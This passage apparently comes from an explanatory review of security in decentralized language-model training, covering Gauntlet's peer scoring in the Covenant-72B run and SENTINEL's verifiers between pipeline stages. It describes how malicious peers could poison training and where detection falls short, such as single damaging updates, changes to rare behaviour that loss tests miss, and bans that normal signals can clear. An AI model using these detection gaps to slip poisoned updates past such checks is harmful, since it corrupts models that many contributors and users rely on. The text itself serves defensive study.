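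In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, validators could test only five peers per round, and the system combined the updates of the 15 highest-scoring peers. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile peer may escape detection, or do harm with a single update before its score falls. They rescale all updates to the same length, which they say greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine peers in practice. A test of average loss would probably also miss an update that changes the model's behaviour only in rare situations.

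The scheme works best when all peers hold the same model. An earlier version let the models diverge, which made it hard to tell whether a poor score came from a bad update or from a difference between the peer's model and the validator's. Gossip averaging creates such differences by design.

Covenant-72B used Gauntlet to train on about 1.1 trillion tokens with at least 70 different participants. On average, 24.4 peers submitted an update in each round, and the system used 16.9 of those updates. Cheating does not explain all of the unused 31%, because the system accepted at most 20 updates per round and also left out late or poor ones. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, an older model that Meta trained in data centres on nearly twice as much text. The result shows that open participation did not prevent successful training,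 but it does not show how well the system would withstand a determined attacker.

### SENTINEL: checking signals between layers

When a model is too large for one peer, different peers can hold different layers and pass intermediate results along a chain. A false result corrupts everything that later peers compute from it, and an honest peer may look like the culprit. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that random audits can be too slow here, because some attacks ruin training within a few steps. Repeating all the work would catch these attacks but would use half the available machines.

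SENTINEL instead places a trusted verifier between each pair of stages. The verifier keeps a running average of past signals and flags a worker whose signal is unusually far from it. Five violations lead to a ban, but a worker can clear one by sending 100 normal signals in a row. A deviation 100 times the permitted size leads to an immediate ban. When a verifier flags a worker, it warns the later verifiers so that they do not flag honest workers for the damage.

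The SENTINEL paper proves that training still converges, because any false signal small enough to escape detection has little effect. It reports tests with up to 176 workers and models of up to four billion parameters. In more than 75 attack scenarios, the method caught the most damaging attacks more reliably than the weak ones. It needs an initial period in which all workers are honest, so that the verifiers can learn what normal signals look like. Like the filters in earlier sections, it judges a worker by how unusual its output looks rather than by recomputing the work.
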